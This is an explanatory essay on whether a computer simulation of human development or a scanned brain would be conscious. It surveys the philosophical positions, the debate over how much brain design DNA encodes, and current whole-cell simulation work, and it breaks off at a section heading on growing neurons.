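# Whether a computer simulation of the biology that builds a brain would be conscious

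## The question and the main positions

The question concerns a hypothetical computer program that starts from a fertilized human egg and calculates what its molecules do, moment by moment. The simulated egg divides, its cells specialize, and an embryo forms and develops until the computer's memory holds the state of a complete brain inside a complete body. The brain behaves like ours, so the body it controls cries, learns to talk and one day reports that its knee hurts. Philosophers of mind and consciousness scientists disagree about whether any pain would be felt. Some hold that the program would have experiences, as a child does, while others hold that it would only describe a system that has them. The same dispute covers a program that skips the embryo and runs a copy of an adult's brain.

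Nobody can run either program today. Better engineering would not end the disagreement, which is about what consciousness depends on and whether a computer can provide it.

### Terms

In this debate, consciousness means subjective experience. The usual starting point is Thomas Nagel's 1974 formula that a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), prefers to define consciousness by example. The sting you feel when you pinch your hand is conscious, but your knowledge that pomegranates are red was not conscious five minutes ago, when you had no reason to think about fruit. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. The simulated child's talk would be good evidence of intelligence,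 but the question about the knee would still be open.

A simulation is a computation whose states people use to represent the states of another process as it unfolds. In weather forecasting, for example, numbers in a computer stand for pressure, temperature and wind speed. Kanai and Ma (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that this relation depends partly on the people using the simulation, because they decide which number stands for what.

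Emulation is a closer kind of copying. The word comes from computing, where a program on a laptop can run the games of an old console by going through the console's own internal steps. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied it to brains. An emulation in this sense is a simulation of a particular nervous system, detailed enough to reproduce its internal dynamics as well as its behaviour. They also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), receives inputs I, produces outputs O and changes by a rule f:

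x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with states X(t) and its own rule F, matches the first outwardly if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F = f under a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states. A copy of a brain probably could not meet this standard exactly, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the weaker standard that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does only what the original might have done.

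A physical system implements a program when the system's own states and transitions carry out that program. When someone presses 2 + 3 on a pocket calculator, its circuits pass through states that correspond to the steps of that sum, and if they had pressed 4 + 9, the circuits would have passed through the states for that sum instead. Kanai and Ma insist that implementation depends on what the system would have done with other inputs, because otherwise a film of a calculator would implement addition too. A computer that simulates a brain certainly implements some program, but much of the debate is about whether it also implements whatever the brain itself carries out.

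The last term is level of description, the grain at which someone describes a system. Suppose two librarians put the same shelf in alphabetical order, one by swapping neighbouring books over and over, the other by sorting small piles and merging them. They do the same thing at the level of the result but not at the level of the method. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate this with two sorting programs and add a third level, the physical parts that carry out the method. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, including spiking neurons (level 4), protein concentrations (level 7) and quantum interactions (level 11). In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need level 4 to 6, though two participants thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least initially.

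### Growing a brain and copying one

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a way to copy a brain. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices, scan each slice at a resolution of a few nanometres, and turn the images into a software model of the neurons and their connections. They would need to know what the parts are, how they connect, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not how the whole brain produces thought.

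The growing route replaces the brain scan with a simulation of development that starts from the genome and the egg around it. How much of a brain the genome specifies is a question for biology. Growing a brain would also require a finer simulation than the workshop participants mostly had in mind for copying one, since gene activity first appears at level 7 of their list of levels.

Only copying a brain could reproduce a particular person. Identical twins have the same genome but different memories, because memories depend on what happens to a brain after its early development. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of one brain. A brain grown in simulation would be generic at first and then become a new person. To reproduce a given adult,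 the program would also need a record of everything that had happened to that adult, including chance molecular events.

### An argument in two premises

The case for a conscious simulation rests on two claims:

1. *Possibility*: a computer can simulate a brain faithfully.
2. *Preservation*: a faithful simulation preserves whatever fixes the brain's conscious states.

If both are true, a faithful simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious.

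*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) divides the possibility premise into two conditions. The brain's dynamics must be computable in principle, and the simulation must be tractable on hardware that someone could physically build. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a brain might well meet the first condition and fail the second. That would be a bigger problem for engineers than for philosophers, who can still ask whether the program would be conscious if it ran.

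The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, states the argument using a functional isomorph of a brain, a system with the same functional organization but different parts. In it, computational stand-ins perfectly duplicate the inputs and outputs of each neuron and of any other component that turns out to matter. Chalmers grants that this is a substantive assumption, because no program could duplicate a neuron's behaviour if that behaviour were not computable. He then argues that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same pattern of causal organization have the same conscious states. Simulation preserves properties of this kind, such as being a computer, since a simulated computer really is a computer. If consciousness is also an organizational invariant, a simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious too.

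The answer depends heavily on what counts as a faithful simulation. Seth notes that digital computers only approximate continuous and random processes. An approximation may be good enough, depending on which features of the brain matter to consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on what they call scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, larger-scale events are not sensitive to the details below. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program does without tracking individual electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains are more like turbulent fluids, a faithful simulation has to include finer detail. But if consciousness requires the actual chemistry, finer detail will not help, because the simulation still only computes numbers that represent the chemistry.

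Biology bears mainly on the possibility premise because it helps establish how much a computer could reproduce and from what starting data. The evidence includes what DNA contains, how well biologists can simulate a cell or a growing embryo, and how closely simulated worms and flies match the real animals. Even a perfect simulated fly would not be evidence for or against the preservation premise.

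The thought experiments concern the premise that a faithful simulation would preserve consciousness. Its supporters ask what would happen to a woman's experience if surgeons replaced her neurons one at a time with silicon parts that did the same job. Its opponents reply that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The claim that a rock "runs" any program, given a clever enough interpretation of its states, threatens every version of the premise that rests on computation, because it casts doubt on whether running a program is a definite physical fact. A computer simulating four logic gates shows how a machine can copy another's behaviour without copying its causal structure, the pattern of physical cause and effect among its actual parts. The biology of living neurons matters both to this premise and to the premise that a faithful simulation can be built. If a neuron's signalling is inseparable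 from its metabolism, a faithful simulation is harder to build and may also lack something that no simulation contains.

### Four positions

Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Hilary Putnam set out the view in the 1960s, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* calls it probably the dominant one among computer scientists. Chalmers's view has the same consequence for simulated brains. Supporters disagree about what the right computation is. If only inputs and outputs matter, a giant table listing a response to every possible history of inputs would qualify. To exclude the table, Kanai and Ma require internal states that make a causal difference within the machine itself, rather than states picked out by an observer. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organization, a simulation with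 that organization is conscious, and that calling it a simulation is no objection.

Non-computational functionalists agree that consciousness depends on what a system does, but deny that the relevant activity is computation. Seth cites the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Jesse Prinz for this position. Digestion is a function that symbol manipulation cannot perform, and the brain may have similar functions. Seth's candidates include continuous electromagnetic fields, freely diffusing neurotransmitters and fine-grained timing. Turing computation, the step-by-step rule-following of digital computers, depends only on the order of the steps, not their timing. On this view, a digital simulation could lack what consciousness depends on, while another artificial device with the right fields or timing could have it.

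Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. John Searle introduced the term for his view that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of neurobiological states. Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Schwitzgebel classes Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith as holding similar views. Their reasons concern metabolism and the way cells maintain themselves. Biological naturalism may be less opposed to functionalism than it looks. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) treats it as a guide to which kinds of information processing are crucial, and so as partly compatible with functionalism.

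According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness is identical to a system's integrated causal structure. The symbol Φ (phi) stands for the amount of this integration. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, describes the properties IIT appeals to as neither computational nor distinctively biological. A silicon machine could therefore be conscious if its parts affected one another in the right way, and Christof Koch, another well-known proponent, accepts that consciousness may be widespread. But IIT does not imply that an ordinary computer running a perfect brain simulation would be conscious, because its physical parts are still wired as a computer's, whatever the program represents.

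Campero and colleagues stress that someone can reject computational functionalism and still think some digital machines could be conscious, and IIT is an example of such a view. Someone can also accept that the right computation is enough for consciousness but think it has to be analogue, in which case no digital computer could perform it.

### Which materials would do

Computational functionalism leads to substrate independence, the claim that the same conscious states can occur in systems made of different materials. This does not mean that any material will do. A doorstop can be a brick, a wooden wedge or an iron dog, but a sheet of tissue paper will not hold a door. Philosophers distinguish the role, a pattern of causes and effects (the door pushes against the stop and stays in place), from the realizer, the physical mechanism that fills the role.

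Seth therefore prefers "substrate flexibility", the idea that conscious states may be possible in some materials other than carbon-based tissue, but not in all of them. He thinks computational functionalism implies some flexibility, but that someone could also think silicon might work for reasons unrelated to computation. A simulated brain could be conscious only if silicon is one of the materials that can support consciousness.

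None of this shows whether consciousness depends on what neurons do (the role) or on what they physically are (the realizer). *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports Block's argument that introspection alone cannot settle the question. People know that they are conscious, but they cannot tell by introspection which of the two is responsible.

### Whether an upload survives

Uploading, or copying a brain into a computer, also raises the question of whether the copy would be the same person as the original. Chalmers separates this from the question of whether the copy would be conscious. Suppose that a machine scans Dave's brain, starts a simulation of it and leaves Dave unharmed. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the simulation DigiDave. Even if both are conscious, it is natural to think that Dave is still BioDave and that DigiDave is someone else. It is then hard to see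 why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave, and Chalmers is unsure about this. A brain grown from a simulated egg does not raise the question, because there was no earlier person to survive.

### What philosophers think

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports answers on consciousness from 1,020 respondents, who could endorse more than one answer.

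| View of consciousness | Accept or lean toward | Chose only this |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.04% | 29.51% |
| Dualism (the mind is not wholly physical) | 21.96% | 20.00% |
| Identity theory (mental states are brain states) | 13.33% | 11.47% |
| Panpsychism (consciousness is a basic feature of matter) | 7.55% | 6.08% |
| Eliminativism (consciousness, as usually conceived, does not exist) | 4.51% | 3.82% |
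| Other | 29.12% | – |

Functionalism was the most popular answer, but only a third of respondents chose it. The figures are also a poor guide to opinion on simulated brains, because the question did not separate computational from non-computational functionalism or offer biological naturalism or IIT as an answer. Dualists can also accept the preservation premise. Campero and colleagues cite Chalmers's argument that the right computational organization might give rise to consciousness by a law of nature, even if consciousness is something beyond the physical.

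A question about other minds is more relevant. Among 1,092 respondents, 39.19% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.83% rejected it or leaned against it. For flies, 34.52% accepted or leaned toward consciousness and 38.37% rejected it or leaned against it. For worms, the figures were 24.18% and 46.61%. Many philosophers therefore doubt that the real animals whose nervous systems researchers simulate are conscious. On a question about uploading, 54.23% of 1,016 respondents chose "death" and 27.46% chose "survival". The question asked only about survival, so those who chose "death" may still think that the upload would be conscious.

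## Does DNA contain the program for a brain?

A simulation of brain development has to start from a genome, and a human genome would fit on a memory stick. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome contains so little data. The developmental biologist P. Z. Myers replied that Kurzweil had misunderstood what DNA does. Their dispute is relevant to how much starting data a simulated embryo would need and how much work would remain once the programmers had it.

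### Kurzweil and Myers

In August 2010 Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of technology. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported his calculation of how much code it would take to simulate a brain. The genome has three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of the sequence is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that lossless compression would shrink it to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, which gave 25 million bytes, or by his reckoning a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neurobiologist at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

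Kurzweil's premise was that the genome contains the design of the brain. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called this "utterly false". DNA specifies proteins and contains regulatory sequences that make cells respond to their surroundings, but what a protein does depends on the other molecules it meets. Myers's examples include RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he says Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB switches on one group of proteins, which starts the cell making more protein, and switches off another group. Overall, it controls how fast cells multiply. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the effect on others, and could not have worked it out from the sequence. Myers concluded that the program is development, with the genome as its data.

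He also complained that nobody could yet calculate how a protein folds from its sequence. Software such as AlphaFold now routinely makes good predictions for many proteins. But knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to predict everything it will do in a cell with thousands of other proteins, so his main objection still holds.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from DNA, but had used the size of the genome to argue that simulating a brain would not take trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is repetitive, and that the cerebellum, for example, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, quotes this reply and rejects it. He argues that if a small seed starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity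 of the result. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't tell you how much information is in the games that run on it. As for repetition, the pyramidal neurons of the cortex share a general shape, but each has its own branches and connections that the genome does not specify.

Neither Kurzweil nor Myers thought that DNA lists the brain's connections. In *One Half an Argument*, his earlier reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that the connection data alone would be a million times larger than the genome. He explained the gap by processes that start with randomness and then organize themselves. Myers has no objection in principle to an artificial brain. The two disagree about whether a small genome means a simple brain.

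### The size of a wiring list

Kurzweil's figure for the uncompressed genome is about right. At 2 bits each, 3.1 billion base pairs hold 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

Suppose that the genome were a wiring list, which named the target of every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and picking out one of them takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. With 10¹⁴ connections, the list would need

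10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes.

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and the list would still leave out the strength of each connection. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) repeats the calculation for 100 billion neurons and gets 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He describes the genome as "at least six orders of magnitude" too small, although by his own figures the factor is slightly less than a million.

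The list of connections would be shorter if each neuron connected only to some of its nearest 100,000 neighbours. Naming a target would then take 17 bits, but the whole list would still take more than 200 terabytes. *Constructive connectomics* puts a naive list for a mouse brain at roughly 10 terabytes and argues that such figures overestimate the information needed, because they allow for wirings that no growing brain would produce.

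A small animal's genome can have enough room to specify every connection in its brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible pair takes about 90,000 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the worm's genome, which can hold about 200 million bits. That is enough for about two thousand copies of the table, though it doesn't show that the genome contains one. Genome size is also a poor guide to how complex an animal's brain is. The human genome is only about thirty times larger than the worm's, and Zador notes that a lungfish's genome is more than forty times larger than ours.

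### Short rules and hard work

If the human genome cannot list the brain's connections, it must encode rules that produce them. Short rules can wire very large networks. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Zador gives the example of a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule is also short, but carrying it out takes an enormous search. A rule's length is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it requires, and a short rule may be very hard to discover.

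Kurzweil's argument still has a sound idea behind it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, so those digits have low complexity, however random they look. If a brain developed by a fixed calculation from its genome, it could be no more complex than the genome plus the rules for unpacking it. Interactions between cells would then add no information in this sense, contrary to what Myers says.

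But a compressed file is useless without software to open it. In an embryo, the contents of the egg and the laws of physics do that job, and Kurzweil's 25 million bytes include neither. Information also enters during development, through chance events and later through the senses. Myers's chip example illustrates this later addition well, since the games on a computer come from programmers and not from the chip. Kurzweil's figure is therefore at best an estimate of what DNA contributes, not of how much code a brain simulation would need.

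### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck". Whatever evolution has built into an animal's nervous system has to pass through the genome in each generation, and he thinks a great deal does. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The rules must therefore be able to specify particular skills as well as a general layout.

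Biologists and modellers have proposed several kinds of rules. *Constructive connectomics* describes a scheme in which the family tree of dividing cells leaves gradients of gene activity across the brain, and axons, the long fibres of neurons, navigate by those gradients. Another mechanism uses the neurons' own activity. Days before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous firing cross the retina and help to wire it to the next stage of the visual system. *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* turns this into an algorithm in which waves spread through one layer of artificial neurons and the next layer picks up their pattern through a local learning rule. A simulated embryo would need this electrical activity as well as the activity of its genes.

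Simple rules like these work well for producing maps and repeated modules, but it is less obvious how they could give a spider the ability to spin a web. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore tested whether a small artificial "genome" could specify a network with a particular skill. In their setup, a large artificial neural network, the p-network (for phenotype), performs a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. A smaller one, the g-network (for genome), sets the p-network's connections. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, analogous to the molecular tags on a real neuron's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair specifies the whole p-network.

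The researchers trained the p-network briefly on its task, trained the g-network to approximate the resulting connections, and rebuilt the p-network from the g-network's output. For the digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well a freshly built p-network did before any training of its own, which they call its innate performance. On these image tasks, guessing would be right 10% of the time.

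| Task | Size of p-network (parameters) | Compression | Innate score | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the connections of the digit network, its initial score fell to chance. The g-network had therefore captured which neurons should connect strongly to which, as well as the right mixture of strengths. The method also worked on video games. In BeamRider, where the player shoots enemy ships, innate performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, they report near-final performance at only 4.9-fold compression, with a modest decline beyond that. Cheetahs trained from random connections often tumbled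 or slid on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally.

Starting from a g-network trained on digits made learning on pictures of clothing somewhat slower than starting from random connections. A g-network trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original connections would have, with 92 times fewer parameters. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) later applied the method to networks that learn a series of tasks by adding modules. In the directly trained networks, connections in the newest modules were less compressible than those in older ones, but connections generated by a g-network were about equally compressible in every module.

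These experiments are good evidence that compact rules for skilled networks exist, but much weaker evidence about real genomes. The highest compression was thousands-fold, and a human brain would need several hundred thousand-fold. Larger networks may compress further, since Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the minimum size of a g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But that minimum only guarantees enough labels to tell the neurons apart, and the resulting network may still perform its task poorly. Shuvaev and colleagues also say their method is not a realistic model of development. It feeds what the p-network learned straight back into the "genome", which real evolution cannot do.

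They tested whether the rebuilt network could do the task, not whether it had the same connections as the original. A genome would pass the same kind of test if the simulated brain it produced worked. This is a much weaker requirement than reproducing a particular brain.

### A generative model

A g-network calculates connections directly, whereas DNA acts through molecules in a cell. In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney propose a way to think about this difference, but first they reject the usual metaphors. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular piece of brain, as part of a blueprint corresponds to part of a building. Nor does development follow explicit instructions that run in order and fix every detail, as the word "program" suggests. They prefer to compare DNA to a recipe, because a recipe relies on chemistry it doesn't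 describe, but they find this metaphor too vague to build a model on.

Their alternative comes from machine learning. An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses data, such as pictures of horses, into a small set of numbers called latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs the pictures from them. For this to work, the latent variables have to capture what horses have in common. In some versions, the decoder can also turn new values of these variables into pictures of horses that never existed. The latent variables and the decoder together make up a generative model. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that evolution acts as the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

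On their account, DNA directly encodes how strongly molecules stick to one another. Proteins bind to some stretches of DNA more readily than to others, and this affects which genes are active in which cells. In a few cases, this control resembles a logic circuit. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Most genes work more like noisy dimmer switches, and each affects many others.

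Mitchell and Cheney illustrate the combined effect with a drawing that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball rolls down a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. Ropes underneath pull the landscape into shape, and each peg holding the ropes represents a gene. Moving one peg changes the slope in many places. Where the valleys divide, a small random push can determine which way the ball goes.

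An embryo, unlike an ordinary decoder, keeps rebuilding itself. The fertilized egg begins with proteins and with DNA packed in a way that exposes some sequences and hides others. As cells divide and specialize, they make new proteins and repack the DNA, so the same genome has different effects in different cells.

The most important part of the proposal for a simulation is that the genome does not encode how proteins fold, how membranes stretch or how cells stick together. In a real embryo, physics supplies all of this. In a computer, a program has to calculate it, so, as Mitchell and Cheney point out, a virtual genome needs a virtual physics to operate in. Simulating that physics would be harder than loading the genome's 775 megabytes.

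They compare the genome to an autoencoder but don't claim that it literally is one. The analogy accounts for several known facts, for example that most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes. It does not yet provide a way to predict a brain from a DNA sequence.

### Whether growth has shortcuts

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that programmers cannot calculate a brain's finished wiring without simulating the embryo's growth. The information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy, and the starting point contains no picture of the finished network. At each step of growth, active genes make products that change which genes become active next. Some steps can happen only at one moment, because they depend on a state that earlier steps have just produced.

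His argument draws on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations, so the complete rule fits in eight bits. Yet with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no general method can predict what every starting row will eventually produce.

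Hiesinger told TechTalks, in *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), that a gigabyte of genome "can produce much much more information through a growth process". This is consistent with the point about Kolmogorov complexity because he is using "information" in a different sense. The shortest program for a pattern may be tiny even though the pattern's full description is huge and can only be found by running the program.

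Rule 110 shows that a growth process can lack shortcuts, but it doesn't show that brain development lacks them. Many simple rules have predictable results, such as the one that produces a grid. The g-network of Shuvaev and colleagues gives the strength of any connection in one calculation without growing anything, so decoding compressed wiring doesn't always require growth. Development is also predictable in outline, since we know without a simulation that a cat embryo will become a cat. Hiesinger's argument is most convincing about the fine details of wiring, where small differences at one step can alter what is possible at the next.

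Even if he is right, his argument doesn't settle how much detail a growth simulation must include. Whole-cell models and simulators of growing tissue are relevant to that question. His argument also doesn't rule out copying a finished brain, because a scan records wiring that growth and experience have already produced.

### What the genome leaves out

A simulation of human development would need to describe the egg as well as its DNA. Mitchell and Cheney observe that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins, so they are partly a product of DNA in the previous generation. But a program that started from the child's DNA alone would have no proteins to read the first gene. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that the genome and the egg together may be the better candidate for the generative model.

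The embryo also needs suitable surroundings. In some reptiles the temperature of the egg determines whether the animal becomes male or female, and ants with the same genome can become workers or queens. A human embryo needs a womb that supplies oxygen, nutrients and hormones, and the program would have to represent at least their effects.

Chance is harder to supply correctly. Molecules collide at random and genes switch on in irregular bursts, so genetically identical animals turn out differently even when raised in almost identical conditions. A program could imitate this with random numbers of the right kind, but the genome contains no record of the accidents that shaped a particular person's brain.

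Experience adds to the differences. When young rats first explore outside the nest, neurons in the hippocampus begin to fire at particular places, which Zador takes as evidence that the capacity to map space is innate. The maps depend on where the rat goes. People are born with circuits that help them recognize faces, but they have to learn whose faces they are. A simulated child would need a simulated body and something to perceive, or it would never acquire most of what an adult brain contains.

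If programmers ran the program twice with Kurzweil's genome and a perfect model of the egg, but with different random numbers each time, they would get two different human brains, neither a copy of his. Either would still raise the question of whether a simulated brain has experiences.

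## Simulating a cell and growing a nervous system

No one has a perfect model of a human egg. The most completely simulated cell is a bacterium with 493 genes, which the J. Craig Venter Institute made by removing genes its ancestor could live without. Other simulations model the growth of nervous tissue, with many more cells but far less biology in each. Growing a brain in a computer would require both many cells and detailed biology in each one.

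### How a whole-cell model works

A whole-cell model is a program meant to account for every gene and every kind of molecule in a cell. Its programmers begin with the reaction network, a list of which molecules turn into which others, how fast, and which proteins speed up each reaction. The program then calculates how the amount of each molecule changes.

Small molecules such as sugars are usually so numerous that random collisions average out. For these, programmers use ordinary differential equations, which give the rate of change of each concentration. For ATP, the molecule that cells spend as energy, the equation has the form

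d[ATP]/dt = rate of production − rate of use.

A cell makes a protein by copying the gene into messenger RNA, which molecular machines called ribosomes then read. The minimal bacterium has about 200 messenger RNA molecules at a time for 452 protein-coding genes. Averages work badly here because many genes have no messenger RNA at a given moment, so the program simulates individual events with random numbers. In the standard method, which Daniel Gillespie published in the 1970s, each possible reaction i has a current probability per second, aᵢ, and these add up to a total, a. The program draws a random waiting time that averages 1/a, picks reaction i with probability aᵢ/a, updates the counts and repeats. Because the draws are random, two runs from the same starting point produce different cells.

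This method treats the cell as a well-stirred liquid. To track where molecules are, programmers divide the cell into tiny cubes. Molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes and can react only when they meet, so a messenger RNA has to drift to a ribosome before the cell can make protein from it.

The program also has to keep the different calculations synchronized. Gene activity determines how many enzymes the cell has, enzymes determine how fast metabolism runs, and metabolism supplies the building blocks for more RNA and protein. Programs usually handle this by running each calculation separately for a short interval, exchanging the results and continuing.

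### The first whole-cell models

Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first whole-cell model in 2012. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with only 525 genes, and divided its activity into 28 modules for processes such as copying DNA and making proteins. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) describes how the modules are connected through sixteen shared variables that hold the state of the cell. Each module reads the variables it needs and runs on its own for one simulated second. The program then combines the results and starts the next second. The model has 1,900 parameters, taken from more than 900 publications, and its code fills nearly 3,000 pages.

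Estimates of the computing time needed to simulate one cell division range from 10 hours, in *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, to about a day. The real cell takes about 10 hours to divide. Karr and colleagues simulated 128 cells, and *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that the results agreed with experimental data on doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression.

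In a later study, Sanghvi and coworkers tested the model more stringently by deleting genes one at a time in the program and comparing its growth rates with those of real bacteria lacking the same genes. Where the rates differed, they used the size of the error to predict how fast certain enzymes must work, and laboratory measurements confirmed the predictions. Some of the new values differed from the published ones by a factor of up to 10,000. These results are good evidence that the model had captured something real about the cell, and also that the published numbers used in such models can be badly wrong.

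Georgouli and colleagues report that less than 30% of the parameters in the *M. genitalium* model came from experimental measurements. A later model of *E. coli* used only measured values, but it covered 1,214 genes, a little over 40% of those whose function is well known. Its developers found that the published speeds of ribosomes, and of the enzymes that copy genes into RNA, were too low to produce the growth biologists observe. A yeast model covers all 6,447 of that organism's genes and uses some measurements from other species.

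### The minimal cell

The stripped-down bacterium, JCVI-syn3A (Syn3A), is easier to simulate. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues modelled it with more than 7,200 reactions in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022). They took the cell's outline and the positions of its 503 ribosomes from microscope images, folded a simulated chromosome around the ribosomes, and scattered about 77,000 proteins at random.

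They made two versions. The well-stirred version took about four hours to simulate a whole cell cycle, and they ran it for 207 cells. The spatial version took 8 to 10 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to simulate 20 minutes of a cell's life, so they ran only the first 20 minutes, for eight cells.

The start of DNA copying shows how such a model can produce behaviour that nobody scripted. Syn3A begins to copy its chromosome once a protein called DnaA has formed a filament along part of the DNA. The filament grows at the rate

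k_on × N / (N_A × V) − k_off,

where N is the number of DnaA molecules, V is the cell's volume, and N_A (Avogadro's number) converts a count into a concentration. The constants k_on and k_off, for binding and unbinding, come from laboratory measurements. Since N depends on random gene activity, each simulated cell starts copying at a different time. Among 174 healthy cells, copying began between 3 and 36 minutes into the cycle.

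The other 33 cells ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar, and stopped growing. They recovered when Thornburg and colleagues added one gene that the Venter Institute had removed back to the model. The researchers had not yet tried this in living bacteria.

The simulated cell's surface doubled in 97 minutes on average, and real Syn3A cells double in 105. Messenger RNA survived for about two minutes in the spatial version, much as it does in a related species. The model did worse on DNA. In real growing cells, the region where copying starts was more than three times as common as the region where it ends, but the model's rules allowed a ratio of at most two. Thornburg and colleagues also had to scale the starting concentrations of small molecules from *E. coli*, raise the count of one enzyme from 227 to 775, and assume that the cell begins to divide once its volume has doubled.

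In March 2026, the same group published a three-dimensional simulation of the whole cell cycle, including division. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, a University of Illinois announcement (Yates, 2026), reports that the simulation took six days on two GPUs, one of which was used only to copy the chromosome. This is about 80 times slower than the real cell. On average, the simulated cycle's length was within two minutes of the real one's, but the researchers had used experimental results to refine the model, so the match is not a fully independent test. According to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*, they ran the simulation 50 times and located molecules to within 10 nanometres. Nobody knows how Syn3A separates its two chromosomes, so the program pushes them apart with an artificial force.

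Yates adds that the simulation does not model individual atoms. A protein in it has a position and a set of reactions, but no shape to explain those reactions. Finer models exist, though so far mainly as starting structures for simulations. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) showed how to build Syn3A from particles that each represent a few atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a version half as wide as the real cell, with 7,193 proteins. Simulations of this kind typically advance about 20 femtoseconds (20 millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so a single cell cycle would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps.

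Whole-cell models therefore leave out much of the "virtual physics" that Mitchell and Cheney say a virtual genome would need. Programmers specify what each protein does because the computer cannot calculate it from the gene. The function of 87 of Syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes is unclear.

### Growing neurons in a computer

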